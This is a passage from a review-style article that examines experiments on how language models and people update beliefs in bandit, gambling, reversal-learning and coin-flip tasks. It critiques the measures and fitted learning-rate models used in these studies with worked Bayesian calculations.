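The measure doesn't fully support that conclusion. In the paper's example, the hint concerns the arms worth 20 and 60, but the score counts choices of the arm worth 70, so an agent could believe the hint to the end and still find the best arm. A more direct test would be whether players still preferred the arm worth 20 to the one worth 60 late in the game. The hint was also milder than a false rank label, which directs the agent to the worst option, so the faster recovery here doesn't show that these players updated better than OLMo or Qwen.

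When the hint was correct, people and Centaur still spent about five to seven choices trying other arms after choosing the one it identified as best. An agent that fully trusted the hint would have had no reason to do so. OLMo's behaviour with rank labels was the reverse.

Centaur's checking, however, is probably a habit copied from people. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* reports that Centaur is an existing language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments. In the hint task, its pattern of choices correlated with the human pattern at 0.88 to 0.94, depending on the type of hint, compared with 0.20 to 0.32 for the Bayesian agent. Centaur is therefore useful for simulating people, but its results are weak evidence of how a model without such training would treat a hint.

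It is also unclear how much Centaur's predictions depend on its instructions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested it on four tasks, including a bandit task, after removing the task instructions or replacing them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than specialised cognitive models did on all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical patterns in the records of choices, though its predictions were significantly better with the original instructions.

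This objection applies only partly to the hint task. Liu and Ding gave Centaur records of human choices to continue, but in the games of Su and colleagues, Centaur made every choice itself. On the first choice it had no earlier choices to continue, and it still usually picked the arm named by the most helpful hint. Centaur was evidently using the hint, though it may have understood the rest of the instructions poorly.

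### Where a false instruction acts in people

People do not always recover from false advice as well as the hint task suggests. In *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018) falsely told people that one symbol had the best chance of being correct, then asked them to choose repeatedly between symbols in three fixed pairs. Each pair appeared 80 times with feedback. In earlier experiments of this type, people kept choosing the recommended symbol more often than others that were rewarded at the same rate.

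Tardiff and colleagues compared several explanations by fitting learning models to the choices of 103 people. In one model, the advice distorted learning, so that wins on the recommended symbol raised its estimated value more than usual and losses lowered it less. In another, people learned the symbol's value normally, but the advice added a fixed bonus to that value each time they chose. The model with the bonus fitted best overall. In that model, a person's belief about the symbol can change without changing their choice.

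The two explanations predict different behaviour on long tasks. An agent that counts losses at half weight will eventually abandon a bad option, as in the worked example with the Beta(8,2) prior. A fixed bonus does not shrink with experience, so if it is worth 0.2 on a scale where a certain win is worth 1, the agent will keep favouring the recommended symbol as long as the alternative's win rate is less than 20 percentage points higher. Fitting both models to a language model's choices would help distinguish the two explanations.

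### Personas in a gambling task

A persona, a character that the prompt asks the model to play, can change both the model's expectations and its goals. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 play simulated slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. The rich character had $10,000 and aimed to preserve it, the middle-income one had $500 and aimed for steady growth, and the poor one had $50 and was told to take calculated risks. In each round, the model either stopped or placed a bet that paid double if it won. It also rated the risk and the machine's fairness from 0 to 100.

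The prompt did not tell the model how the three machines worked. One gave the player a 50% chance of winning and another 35%. The third started at 40%, and the chance rose by 5 percentage points after each consecutive loss, up to 80%. Dubedy ran 50 sessions of up to 50 rounds for each combination of persona and machine. The rich persona played an average of 1.1 rounds, the middle-income persona 7.8 and the poor persona 37.4.

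Dubedy argues that the model's beliefs were rigid, mainly because the poor persona's risk ratings hardly changed during a session (the correlation between round number and risk rating was 0.032). Dubedy says a Bayesian learner would have kept revising its estimates, particularly on the machine that lost 65% of the time.

The correlation is weak evidence for this, because it pools all three machines. An agent that updated correctly might raise its risk rating on the 35% machine and lower it or leave it unchanged on the 50% machine, and the changes could cancel out. A correlation with the round number also misses learning that happens early and then levels off, and Dubedy's curves show the ratings settling within about five rounds. Some sessions ended early, so the later rounds may over-represent sessions that had gone well. It also isn't clear that a risk rating should follow the win rate,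 since a bet at even odds is already risky for someone with $50.

The outcomes did give the model some reason to revise its estimate for the 35% machine, but the evidence builds up slowly. The KL divergence is D = 0.046 per round when the true win rate is 0.35 and the alternative is 0.50. An agent that started with even odds between the two rates should typically reach odds of only 1.6 to 1 against the machine being fair after ten rounds, and about 10 to 1 after fifty. If it started at 99 to 1 in favour of a fair machine, it would need about 100 rounds to reach even odds, twice the maximum session length.

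The fairness ratings are a better measure of what the model believed about the machines. They averaged 60.0 for the 50% machine, 54.3 for the 35% machine and 55.5 for the machine with the changing rate. Dubedy takes the small difference between the last two to mean that the model failed to tell very different machines apart. However, if each win resets the changing rate to 40%, that machine wins about 45% of the time in the long run. In that case, the average ratings are in the same order as the true win rates, so the model had learned something from the outcomes.

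The model may still have learned too little. On the 35% machine, it called the machine's fairness "uncertain" in 93% of rounds and judged the machine likely to be biased in only 2%. Uncertainty is reasonable for the first ten or twenty rounds but looks excessive near the end of a fifty-round session. Comparing each round's fairness rating for each machine with the correct posterior given that session's wins and losses would show how much the model underreacted.

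The number of rounds played is even weaker evidence of updating, because the personas had different goals. Someone who wants to preserve $10,000 has good reason to leave at once, since even the fairest machine offers no expected profit on a typical bet. The poor persona's instructions favoured taking risks, so it might have kept playing after concluding that the machine was biased.

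## Bandit experiments with neutral options

Austin and colleagues found that misleading option names kept some of the models they tested choosing poor arms. If a model still sticks with one option when the names are neutral, such as "X" and "Y", the cause is probably how it explores or learns. Researchers often study this by fitting a mathematical model of learning to the language model's choices, and they disagree partly about what the fitted numbers mean.

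### An early test of exploration

*Can large language models explore in-context?* tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. In the main task, the model pressed one of five buttons in each of 100 rounds. The best button gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the others did so 40% of the time.

Nearly every version of the prompt failed. Usually the model soon stopped pressing the best button and never returned to it. This happened in more than 60% of the 20 runs in which GPT-4 played 500 rounds with the plainest prompt. A few versions failed because the model pressed all five buttons about equally often until the end.

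In the only set-up that explored well, GPT-4 received a hint to balance exploration and exploitation, saw each button's average reward instead of a list of past rounds, and reasoned in writing before it answered. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, was set to zero. Over 40 runs of 200 rounds, GPT-4 earned about as much reward as Thompson sampling. When the researchers restored the list of past rounds, GPT-4 again abandoned the best button in some runs, so it may have had trouble working out averages from a long list. On an easier task, where the best of four buttons gave a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%, most GPT-4 set-ups did well by usually pressing the button with the highest average so far.

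### Two planets with neutral names

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 a simpler choice. The model played a space explorer who visited Planet X or Planet Y on each of 100 trials and found either 100 gold coins or nothing. The prompt listed every earlier visit, and the model answered with a single letter. In one condition, both planets paid 25% of the time. In the other, X paid 75% of the time and Y 25%. Wang and colleagues ran each condition 200 times at each of four randomness settings.

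When the planets were equally rewarding and the temperature was zero, 97% of DeepSeek's runs, 95% of Gemini's and 90% of GPT-4.1's made at least 80 of the 100 visits to the same planet. DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets after only 3% of unrewarded visits, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. People in an earlier study divided their visits much more evenly.

With unequal planets, the models did well. In their better settings they found coins on about 73 or 74 of 100 visits, and always visiting X would give 75 on average. This is weak evidence of learning, because the models nearly always chose X on the first trial and X was always the better planet. A model that chose X every time, regardless of the results, would have scored just as well. Wang and colleagues could have ruled out this explanation by making Y the better planet in half the runs.

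The equal condition gives better evidence that outcomes mattered. The models nearly always started with X there too, yet at the strictest setting Gemini made 39% of its visits to Y. A temperature of zero removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, so early results must have led some runs to switch to Y and stay there.

### What the fitted learning rate measures

To explain this behaviour, Wang and colleagues fitted a Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of learning in psychology. It keeps a value V for each option and updates the chosen one after each reward r:

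new V = old V + A × (r − old V)

A is the learning rate. A second formula, the softmax rule, turns the values into choices:

probability of choosing X = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ × (V_X − V_Y)))

The inverse temperature τ sets how deterministic the choices are. At τ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at a very high τ it always picks the option with the higher value.

Suppose A is 0.2, τ is 5, a win counts as 1 and both values start at zero. At first, the agent is equally likely to choose either planet. It visits X and wins, which raises the value of X to 0.2 and the probability of choosing X again to 73%. It then visits X again and finds nothing, so the value of X falls by a fifth, to 0.16. The agent still chooses X with a probability of 69%, a clear preference based on only one win and one loss.

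The fitted learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22 with equal planets and between 0.17 and 0.33 with unequal ones. In almost every case, τ was at or very near 5, the highest value the fit allowed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically, so chance outcomes in early trials lead to a fixed preference.

An agent can have a low learning rate without relying heavily on its prior. At a constant rate of 0.09 to 0.22, an option's starting value loses half its influence after the option has been chosen about three to seven times. An agent that starts with a uniform prior and updates correctly has a learning rate of one third for the first outcome, but its rate falls with each outcome and is below 0.09 from the tenth on. Over 100 trials with fixed win rates, the fitted learner therefore gives old evidence too little weight. If the models learned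 this way, they would not be holding on to a prior.

The fit also has trouble reproducing the observed behaviour. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the value of a planet that pays 25% of the time settles around 0.25. Even with τ at its limit of 5 and the other planet's value at zero, the softmax rule would switch on at least 22% of trials, but the models switched after only 3% to 9% of losses. Either τ needed a much higher limit or the formulas leave out something the models were doing, such as repeating their last choice out of habit. Wang and colleagues argue that the ceiling reflects truly deterministic choice, but suggest adding a habit term to check.

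A habit would also distort the fitted learning rate. For an agent that ignores its outcomes and always picks X, a rough calculation gives the best fit with τ at its upper limit and a learning rate a little over 0.1 if X gives a reward 25% of the time, or a little over 0.2 if it does so 75% of the time. Both learning rates fall within the ranges that Wang and colleagues reported. The models did respond to some outcomes, as Gemini's choices of Y show, but the fitted rates are weak evidence of how much weight those outcomes had.

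Sticking with one of two equal planets also lost no reward, since regret in that condition is zero whatever the model does. But the models had no way to determine that the planets were equal. If an agent with a uniform prior found coins on 5 of 20 visits to X, it would estimate X's win rate at 27% and an untried planet's at 50%, so it would have good reason to try Y. A few unsuccessful visits to Y would not be enough to establish which planet was better. The high rate of sticking is therefore still a sign of under-exploration.

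Another limitation is that the models answered with a single letter, which left them no room to reason. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) found that extended reasoning greatly improved how well models used evidence but only modestly improved how they gathered it. With room to reason, the models in the planet task might have used their records better but still explored too little.

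### Strong reactions to the latest outcome

Other experiments found nearly the opposite of slow learning. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose between options A and B 100 times. After each choice, they showed the model its payoff and what the other option would have paid, so it did not need to explore.

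In one task, option B gave a reward of 9 or nothing and option A gave 6 or nothing. A virtual coin flip decided which option gave its reward on each trial, so B was better on average, by 4.5 to 3. The models chose the option that had given the reward on the previous trial in 87% to 100% of choices, depending on the model and the prompt format, compared with 58% for people. Across all four tasks, this rule matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices and 67% of people's.

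The overall averages somewhat overstate the effect. In another task, the risky option paid 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, so an agent that always chose it would match the one-trial rule about 90% of the time without reacting to any outcome. The models, however, avoided the risky option immediately after a 10-point loss and largely returned to it one trial later. They overreacted to a single outcome and neglected the accumulated record, much as Augenblick and colleagues found in people.

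These models may have switched more readily than those in the planet task because they could see the other option's payoff. After a loss on B, they saw that A had just yielded 6, whereas models in the planet task learned nothing about Planet Y from a failed visit to Planet X. The two experiments also used different models, so a direct test would have to run the same model with and without the extra feedback.

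An agent can also react strongly to wins and weakly to losses. In *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 1.2, now a very old model, on pairs of slot machines with random letters for names. They fitted a Rescorla–Wagner model with separate learning rates, which came out at 0.86 for outcomes better than expected and 0.08 for outcomes worse than expected. At those rates, one win raises a machine's estimated win rate from 0.50 to 0.93, and it takes eight straight losses to bring it back below 0.50. In the long run, such an agent would estimate that a machine that pays 25% of the time pays almost 80% of the time. It would therefore have little reason to switch machines, despite its very high learning rate for wins.

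This asymmetry reversed for the machine the model had not chosen, and it disappeared when the prompt said that someone else was choosing. Schubert and colleagues interpret the pattern as learning that favours one's own choices. A habit of repeating choices could produce similar results, because an agent that repeats a choice after losing looks as if it learned little from the loss. Schubert and colleagues also found the asymmetry in seven other language models, but distinguishing it from habit would again require a habit term in the fitted model.

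### Faster learning than people in a card game

In the Iowa Gambling Task, players choose repeatedly from four decks of cards. Two decks pay more on every card but carry occasional large penalties that make them worse in the long run, so later evidence contradicts an attractive first impression. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and 120 people on 80 rounds of this task. All five models chose the better decks more often than people did. Four of them also shifted towards those decks faster than people and came close to the performance of an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm.

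This is good evidence against a general tendency to keep choosing options that gave early rewards. However, the task is famous, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of it. Li and colleagues reworded the instructions and changed the payoffs to reduce this problem, but a model might still have recognised that the decks with the highest immediate rewards lead to losses over time.

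Li and colleagues also report that the language models had higher "learning rates" than people, but these rates measure something different from the low rates in the planet task. In their model, old values decay over time, and a high rate means that a player relies more on its accumulated outcomes. In a Rescorla–Wagner model, a high rate means that the latest outcome replaces more of the old estimate. A player with a long memory would therefore have a high rate in the first model and a low rate in the second.

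### When the better option changes

In all of these tasks the odds stayed fixed. If the odds can change, old evidence becomes misleading and a player has to decide whether a loss is bad luck or a sign of change. *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested changing odds with newer models and 250 trials per run. The models chose between two planets, and each visit won or lost 100 coins. At any point, either one planet won on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, or both won on 50%. The models were told that the better planet might change "multiple times" but not how often.

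The odds changed once a model had picked the target planet, normally the better one, in at least 7 of its last 10 choices, or after 16 trials if it had not. The three sets of odds came in a set order under the fixed schedule, while under the random schedule the next set was drawn at random. The figures for people come from an existing dataset.

| Player | Schedule | Switched after a loss | Trials spent on the old best planet after a change | Wins |
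|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 126 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 131 |
| People | | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

DeepSeek almost never switched planets after a loss. Under the fixed schedule it scored well below chance, winning 84 times when choosing at random would have won about 125. The rules of the task made this worse, because a good spell ended soon after the model settled on the right planet, while a bad spell lasted the full 16 trials if the model did not switch.

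Gemini and GPT-5.2 were slower to switch than people, but the prompt may have justified most of the difference. If we ignore the periods with equal odds, an agent that knows the 80% and 20% win rates and expects a change about once every 60 trials can never put the odds that a planet is the better one much above 59 to 1. Each loss divides those odds by four, so three losses in a row are enough to make it switch. Since the old planet still wins 20% of the time, this takes up to about five trials on average. The two models took about seven under the fixed schedule. An agent that knew the actual rate of change would have needed only two losses in a row.

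Under the random schedule, all three models seemed to persist longer yet lost less reward after each change. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that the models commit more firmly when their surroundings are unpredictable, but the result may have a simpler explanation in how they measured persistence. Their measure compares each period that has a better planet with the last such period, skipping any period of equal odds in between. Under the random schedule, the same planet is best again in about a quarter of these comparisons, so staying with it is correct. This lengthens the apparent persistence and could lower the average loss by up to a quarter. For Gemini and GPT-5.2, the loss fell by about a fifth. The trial count can also continue past the next change, which is how DeepSeek could average 27 trials when no period lasted more than 16.

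The fitted learning rates suggest that the models persisted for different reasons. DeepSeek's learning rate for losses was only about 0.03, while Gemini's rates for wins and losses were both about 0.25 and its choices were highly deterministic. But these estimates depend on the formulas. When Wang and colleagues let each outcome also move the unchosen planet's value in the opposite direction, Gemini's rates under the fixed schedule became 0.37 for wins and 0.14 for losses, and its choices looked less deterministic. They warn that if the formulas omit a tendency to repeat choices, the determinism parameter can absorb it. This warning applies equally to their first study.

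Li and colleagues also tested how their models adapted to change, using a card-sorting task in which the sorting rule changed without notice after eight correct answers in a row. Four of the five models sorted more cards correctly than people did, and the fifth, DeepSeek-R1, did as well as people. Most of the four better models' errors came from applying the old rule after a change. Even a perfect player would make some of these errors, because the first wrong answer is the only signal that the rule has changed, so they don't necessarily show rigidity.

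### Early commitment to one peer

A model that delegates work to other models faces a bandit problem, with its peers as the arms. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 pass simple arithmetic questions to one of two peers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. Each model completed 30 runs of 50 rounds. The prompt showed how often the model had tried each peer and how often that peer had been right. It also included a reminder that a peer with few attempts might deserve more testing, and left room for written reasoning.

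In most runs, the model sent nearly every question to the same peer, which was the better one in some runs and the worse one in others. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models but still often committed to one peer early. The runs split in the same way when the two peers were equally good.

Choi and colleagues attribute the most extreme cases to overreaction to early outcomes, but a greedy agent with unbiased updating can produce the same split. Suppose the agent begins by trying each peer once. There is a 20% chance that the better peer fails and the worse one succeeds. The agent then never returns to the better peer, because that peer's success rate stays at 0% and the worse peer's can never fall that low. There is a 30% chance of the reverse, so half of all runs are locked into one peer after two questions.

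The stakes were also small, since always choosing the worse peer loses about five correct answers in 50 rounds. Even if a model tested each peer 25 times, the worse one would have the better record in about one run in five. Settling on one peer early was a mistake, but no strategy could have reliably identified the better peer within 50 rounds.

Qwen's behaviour is harder to justify. When peer A was right only 10% of the time and peer B 50%, Qwen still often sent nearly everything to A. A greedy agent that had tried both would get stuck on A in only about 5% of runs. Qwen may have favoured the peer listed first, or it may have treated an untried peer's lack of successes as evidence of failure. Swapping the order of the peers and counting the runs in which Qwen never tried B would help distinguish these explanations.

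A further experiment tested whether Qwen could follow an exploration strategy with peers that were right 60% and 40% of the time. With the usual prompt, Qwen favoured the worse peer at the end of 50% of runs. Adding the UCB formula to the prompt reduced this to 23%, and supplying the calculated UCB scores reduced it to zero. Qwen could therefore use the scores when they were supplied, but could not reliably calculate them itself.

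### Sixteen agents with the same starting point

In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), He, Kuhlman and Deng had groups of sixteen agents, all copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, search a grid of about 10,000 cells for the highest payoff. In each of 15 rounds, every agent chose a cell and could see its own past results and those of three neighbours. They compared a default prompt with a version called LLM-RI, for random initialization. Depending on how rugged the payoff landscape was, LLM-RI groups found a payoff of at least 99 out of 100 in 62% to 76% of games, compared with 25% to 54% for default groups.

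The LLM-RI prompt differs from the default only in the first of fifteen rounds, where one added sentence tells the agent to choose its first cell at random. Without that sentence, the agents chose the centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, so a group of sixteen usually learned the payoff of only one cell in the first round. Groups told to choose at random sampled up to sixteen different cells. The default groups therefore did worse because they began with less evidence, and the comparison gives no reason to think that they weighed their evidence differently.

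Entrenchment also doesn't explain why the agents started at the centre, since they had no results to ignore. The centre is a sensible starting point for a single agent, and a poor one only when fifteen others start there too. He and colleagues suggest that the model did not account for where the other agents would start, but they acknowledge that it may simply tend to pick midpoints. Running the task with one agent would help distinguish these explanations.

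Even with random starts, the LLM-RI agents did worse than statistical search algorithms with the same information, which found a payoff of at least 99 in 91% to 99% of games. The LLM-RI agents chose a cell close to a neighbour's previous choice 86% of the time, more often than the algorithms (about 75%) or people (54%). Agents that copied more also tended to earn more, but the correlation was much weaker for LLM-RI (0.42) than for the algorithms (0.87 to 0.90), which suggests that the language models were less selective about which neighbours they followed.

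## Tasks where the correct belief can be calculated

In most of the bandit experiments, experimenters don't know how strong the model's prior was, so they often can't tell from its choices whether it had a strong prior or underweighted the evidence. They can reduce this ambiguity by using a task where they know the probability of every observation under every hypothesis. Bayes' rule then gives the exact posterior for any prior, so they can check the model's initial belief separately from how it updates. Tasks with coins, coloured buttons and card games allow this, as does a flight-recommendation task in which the experimenter sets the traveller's preferences.

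### Coin flips

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested small open models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B. They gave each model an unfinished sentence like "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities it assigned to "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Across 50 wordings, every model favoured heads. When the prompt stated the coin's bias, models without instruction tuning still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever that bias was, and instruction-tuned models did only slightly better.

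Including actual flips in the prompt worked much better. Three flips brought Llama-3.1-8B's predictions significantly closer to the coin's true bias, although some error remained even after 100 flips.

To examine how the models update, Gupta and colleagues used sequences of 100 coin flips. The coin landed heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips and 25% of the time for the rest. They compared the models with a Beta updater that multiplies its existing counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip. With γ = 1, this is the ordinary Bayesian update for a coin with a fixed bias. With a lower γ, older flips count for less, and the total weight of all flips in a long sequence approaches 1/(1 − γ).

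| Model | Best-fitting γ | Total weight, in flips |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update roughly as Bayes' rule requires and that most of their errors come from poor priors. The fitted values are evidence against entrenchment, because the prior fades along with the old flips. At γ = 0.88, a prior that starts with the weight of ten flips has less weight than a single new flip after twenty more flips.

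However, the same values imply large updating errors if the coin's bias doesn't change. At γ = 0.47, the latest flip carries more than half of the weight. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, an estimate weighted this way would typically be off by about 26 percentage points, compared with about 4 for an estimate that weighted 100 flips equally. A model that weighted outcomes from the arms of a bandit this way would overreact to almost every one, much as Horowitz and Plonsky found with GPT-4o mini.

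Discounting old flips was useful in this test because the coin changed halfway through. The estimate of an updater with γ = 0.88 would typically drop below 0.50 about six flips after the change, while with γ = 1 it would only just reach 0.50 by the end. The models may discount old flips all the time, or only once they detect a change. Fitting γ to sequences from a fixed coin would help show which.

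Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They tested language models for two properties of a Bayesian learner for which the order of the data doesn't matter. The first is the martingale property, which means that the learner's next prediction should, on average, equal its current one. This property is also the basis of a score for tasks with no known answer. The second is that the learner's uncertainty should shrink at a certain rate as data accumulate. They found that the models violated both, and rejected the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

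The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Falck and colleagues set a stricter standard. A learner with γ below 1 can closely follow the general path of a Bayesian estimate, as the coin study found, but it would fail their test of uncertainty because its uncertainty stops shrinking after a handful of flips. It would still have the martingale property, so fading memory can explain only part of what they found.

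### Separating sampling from inference

The coin study gave models all the evidence, so it could not show whether they collect useful evidence themselves. Guiomar and colleagues tested both collecting and using evidence in one game. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three each show red 50% of the time. The player presses a button in each of 2 to 15 rounds, sees red or green, and finally guesses which button is biased. Some buttons are unavailable in some rounds. Only the final guess scores points, so the only reason to press a button is to learn about it.

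Each red result multiplies the odds that the pressed button is the biased one by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each green result divides them by 5. In one 15-round game, button C came up red five times and green twice, A came up red three times and green once, and B and D each came up red once and green once. C's relative weight is 1.8⁵ × 0.2² = 0.76, A's is 1.8³ × 0.2 = 1.17, and B and D have 0.36 each. The correct posterior is 44% for A, 29% for C and 14% for each of the others.

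With little reasoning, the open model gpt-oss-20b chose C, remarking only that C had been red twice, as it was in the first two rounds. With extended reasoning, it listed all 15 results and correctly chose A because A had a higher proportion of reds (75%) than C (71%). Comparing proportions worked here, but it would also favour a button with one red and no greens over one with eight reds and one green, although the second is about 12 times as likely to be the biased one. A correct guess therefore doesn't prove that the model calculated the posterior correctly.

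The best strategy is to press the available button that is currently most likely to be biased, then guess the most likely one at the end. This strategy succeeds 67.8% of the time, averaged over all game lengths. Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often an ideal guesser would succeed using the samples each player had collected. The difference between 67.8% and the ideal guesser's success rate is the player's sampling loss. The difference between the ideal guesser's success rate and the player's own is the inference loss.

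| Player | Sampling loss (points) | Inference loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 7.3 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 7.9 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5 mini, extended reasoning | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, low effort | 7.4 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, extended reasoning | 4.6 | 2.2 |

Across the eight models tested at both levels of effort, extended reasoning cut the average inference loss by 10.9 points, to 2.9, and the average sampling loss by 3.0 points, to 5.1. Several models then drew better conclusions from their evidence than people did, but every model still collected worse evidence than people, despite reasoning at length before sampling. For example, gpt-oss-20b wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens before each sample, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 before its final guess.

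Comparing 10.9 with 3.0 somewhat exaggerates the difference, because bad sampling loses relatively few points in this game. GPT-5 at low effort chose its samples almost without regard to the evidence and lost only 7.3 points by doing so. Proportionally, extended reasoning removed about four fifths of the inference loss and more than a third of the sampling loss.

The sampling loss also doesn't show that models explore too little. The best strategy in this game is to keep pressing the button that currently looks best, so a greedy model would do well. Some of the loss came from preferences unrelated to the evidence, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash's strong preference for button A at low effort.

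How much a model improves in longer games also shows how well it uses evidence. The ideal player's success rate is about 42 points higher in 15-round games than in 2-round games. Models with extended reasoning improved by 40 points on average, while models restricted to a single-token answer improved by only about 3. Centaur, the model trained on human choices, performed near chance here, which is another reason to treat its human-like handling of verbal hints as imitation.

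### Stubborn and forgetful players

Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a model of how each player combined evidence over time. A memory parameter, β, sets the weight of each observation. At β = 0, all observations count equally. If β is positive, the player is forgetful. The latest observation counts fully and each earlier one counts for less, as with γ in the coin study. If β is negative, the first observation counts fully and each later one counts for less. They call this player stubborn because early evidence dominates its final belief.

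For gpt-oss-20b at low effort, β was −2.34. At that value, the second observation has about 10% of the weight of the first and the third about 1%, which fits the model's choice of C in the game above. With extended reasoning, its β rose to −0.05. All eight models were within 0.06 of zero with extended reasoning, though seven were slightly negative. Even a small negative value matters in a long game, since at −0.05 the fifteenth observation counts about half as much as the first. People were slightly forgetful, with a β of 0.08.

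Without extended reasoning, the 28 models showed no general tendency in either direction. β was negative for 14 and positive for 14. Some of the extreme values mean little, because β is poorly determined when a model guesses almost at random. The two Apertus models, with values of −1.8 and −2.5, did so.

Differences in how strongly accumulated evidence affects the final guess explained 63% of the variation in inference loss among the models, more than memory did. The parameter for this strength works like the inverse temperature in the softmax rule. A player with a value of 1, perfect memory and no preference for particular letters picks each button with its posterior probability. For GPT-5, the parameter rose from 0.67 at low effort to 2.06 with extended reasoning.

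The parameter may be low either because the model gives all of its evidence too little weight or because it holds the correct belief but chooses erratically. Halving the weight of the evidence and halving the parameter produce exactly the same choice probabilities, so we can't distinguish these causes from the final guesses.

The task also cannot show whether a model overweights its prior, because all four buttons start out equally likely. A player that gave every observation half weight but always guessed the most likely button would still make no mistakes. The task can reveal uneven weighting of observations, as in the stubborn players.

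### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Measuring the size of an update requires a belief before and after the evidence. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, introduced the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) for this purpose. For a pair of hypotheses, they calculate

observed update = log posterior odds − log prior odds

expected update = log likelihood ratio

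The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between how much a model changes its beliefs and how much Bayes' theorem says it should, measured over many pairs of hypotheses and pieces of evidence. In one example, the hypotheses are that a speaker's favourite author is William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is a stated preference for "social observers". The prior is the probability the model gives to each name without that evidence, and the posterior is the probability it gives with it. The likelihood is the probability the model gives to the evidence after each name. Since all of these probabilities come from the model, the coefficient measures whether the model is consistent with itself, and a model with false ideas about both writers could still get a perfect score.

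Imran and colleagues tested pretrained models from five families, with up to about 15 billion parameters, on 6,460 comparisons each. The BCC correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. In the Llama family, it rose from 0.66 at 1 billion parameters to 0.74 at 8 billion. But in the coin study, size made no clear difference within the Pythia family, and the largest model was slightly worse at using flips. Pythia models improved with size on the BCC, so the benefit of size seems to depend on the task.

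A high BCC doesn't rule out entrenchment. In the weighted form of Bayes' rule, a model with a = 1 and b = 0.5 always changes its log odds by half the correct amount, yet its BCC is 1. The slope of the observed updates against the expected ones is a better measure of b. This slope was below 1 for every model. For the smallest and largest models in each family, it was between 0.30 and 0.48, within the range of 0.2 to 0.5 implied by Edwards's estimate for people. It usually rose with size, but slowly, from 0.38 to 0.46 in the Llama family.

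These slopes probably understate b somewhat. The expected updates come from the probabilities of unusual phrases, which are noisy measures of how informative a phrase is. This noise flattens the slope. Imran and colleagues suspect that the improbability of the phrases explains much of the under-updating. They tested only pretrained models, so the results don't show how post-trained models with extended reasoning would score.

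### Belief and action in repeated games

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used the BCC to track models' beliefs throughout a game. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent of one of two types. Each type chose its actions with fixed probabilities, so each of the opponent's moves had a known likelihood ratio.

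They measured the language model's beliefs by asking it directly and by training a linear probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the opponent's type from the language model's internal activity just before it acts. In most of their tests, the beliefs decoded by the probe were more accurate than the ones the language model stated.

The decoded beliefs also followed Bayes' rule more closely at first, but their BCC had fallen below half its initial value by round 10. It fell that far by the third turn in a three-player poker game and in The Chameleon, a word game in which players try to identify an impostor. For Llama in the two-action game, the slope began near 1 and later dropped below it, so the updates started at about the right size and became too small.

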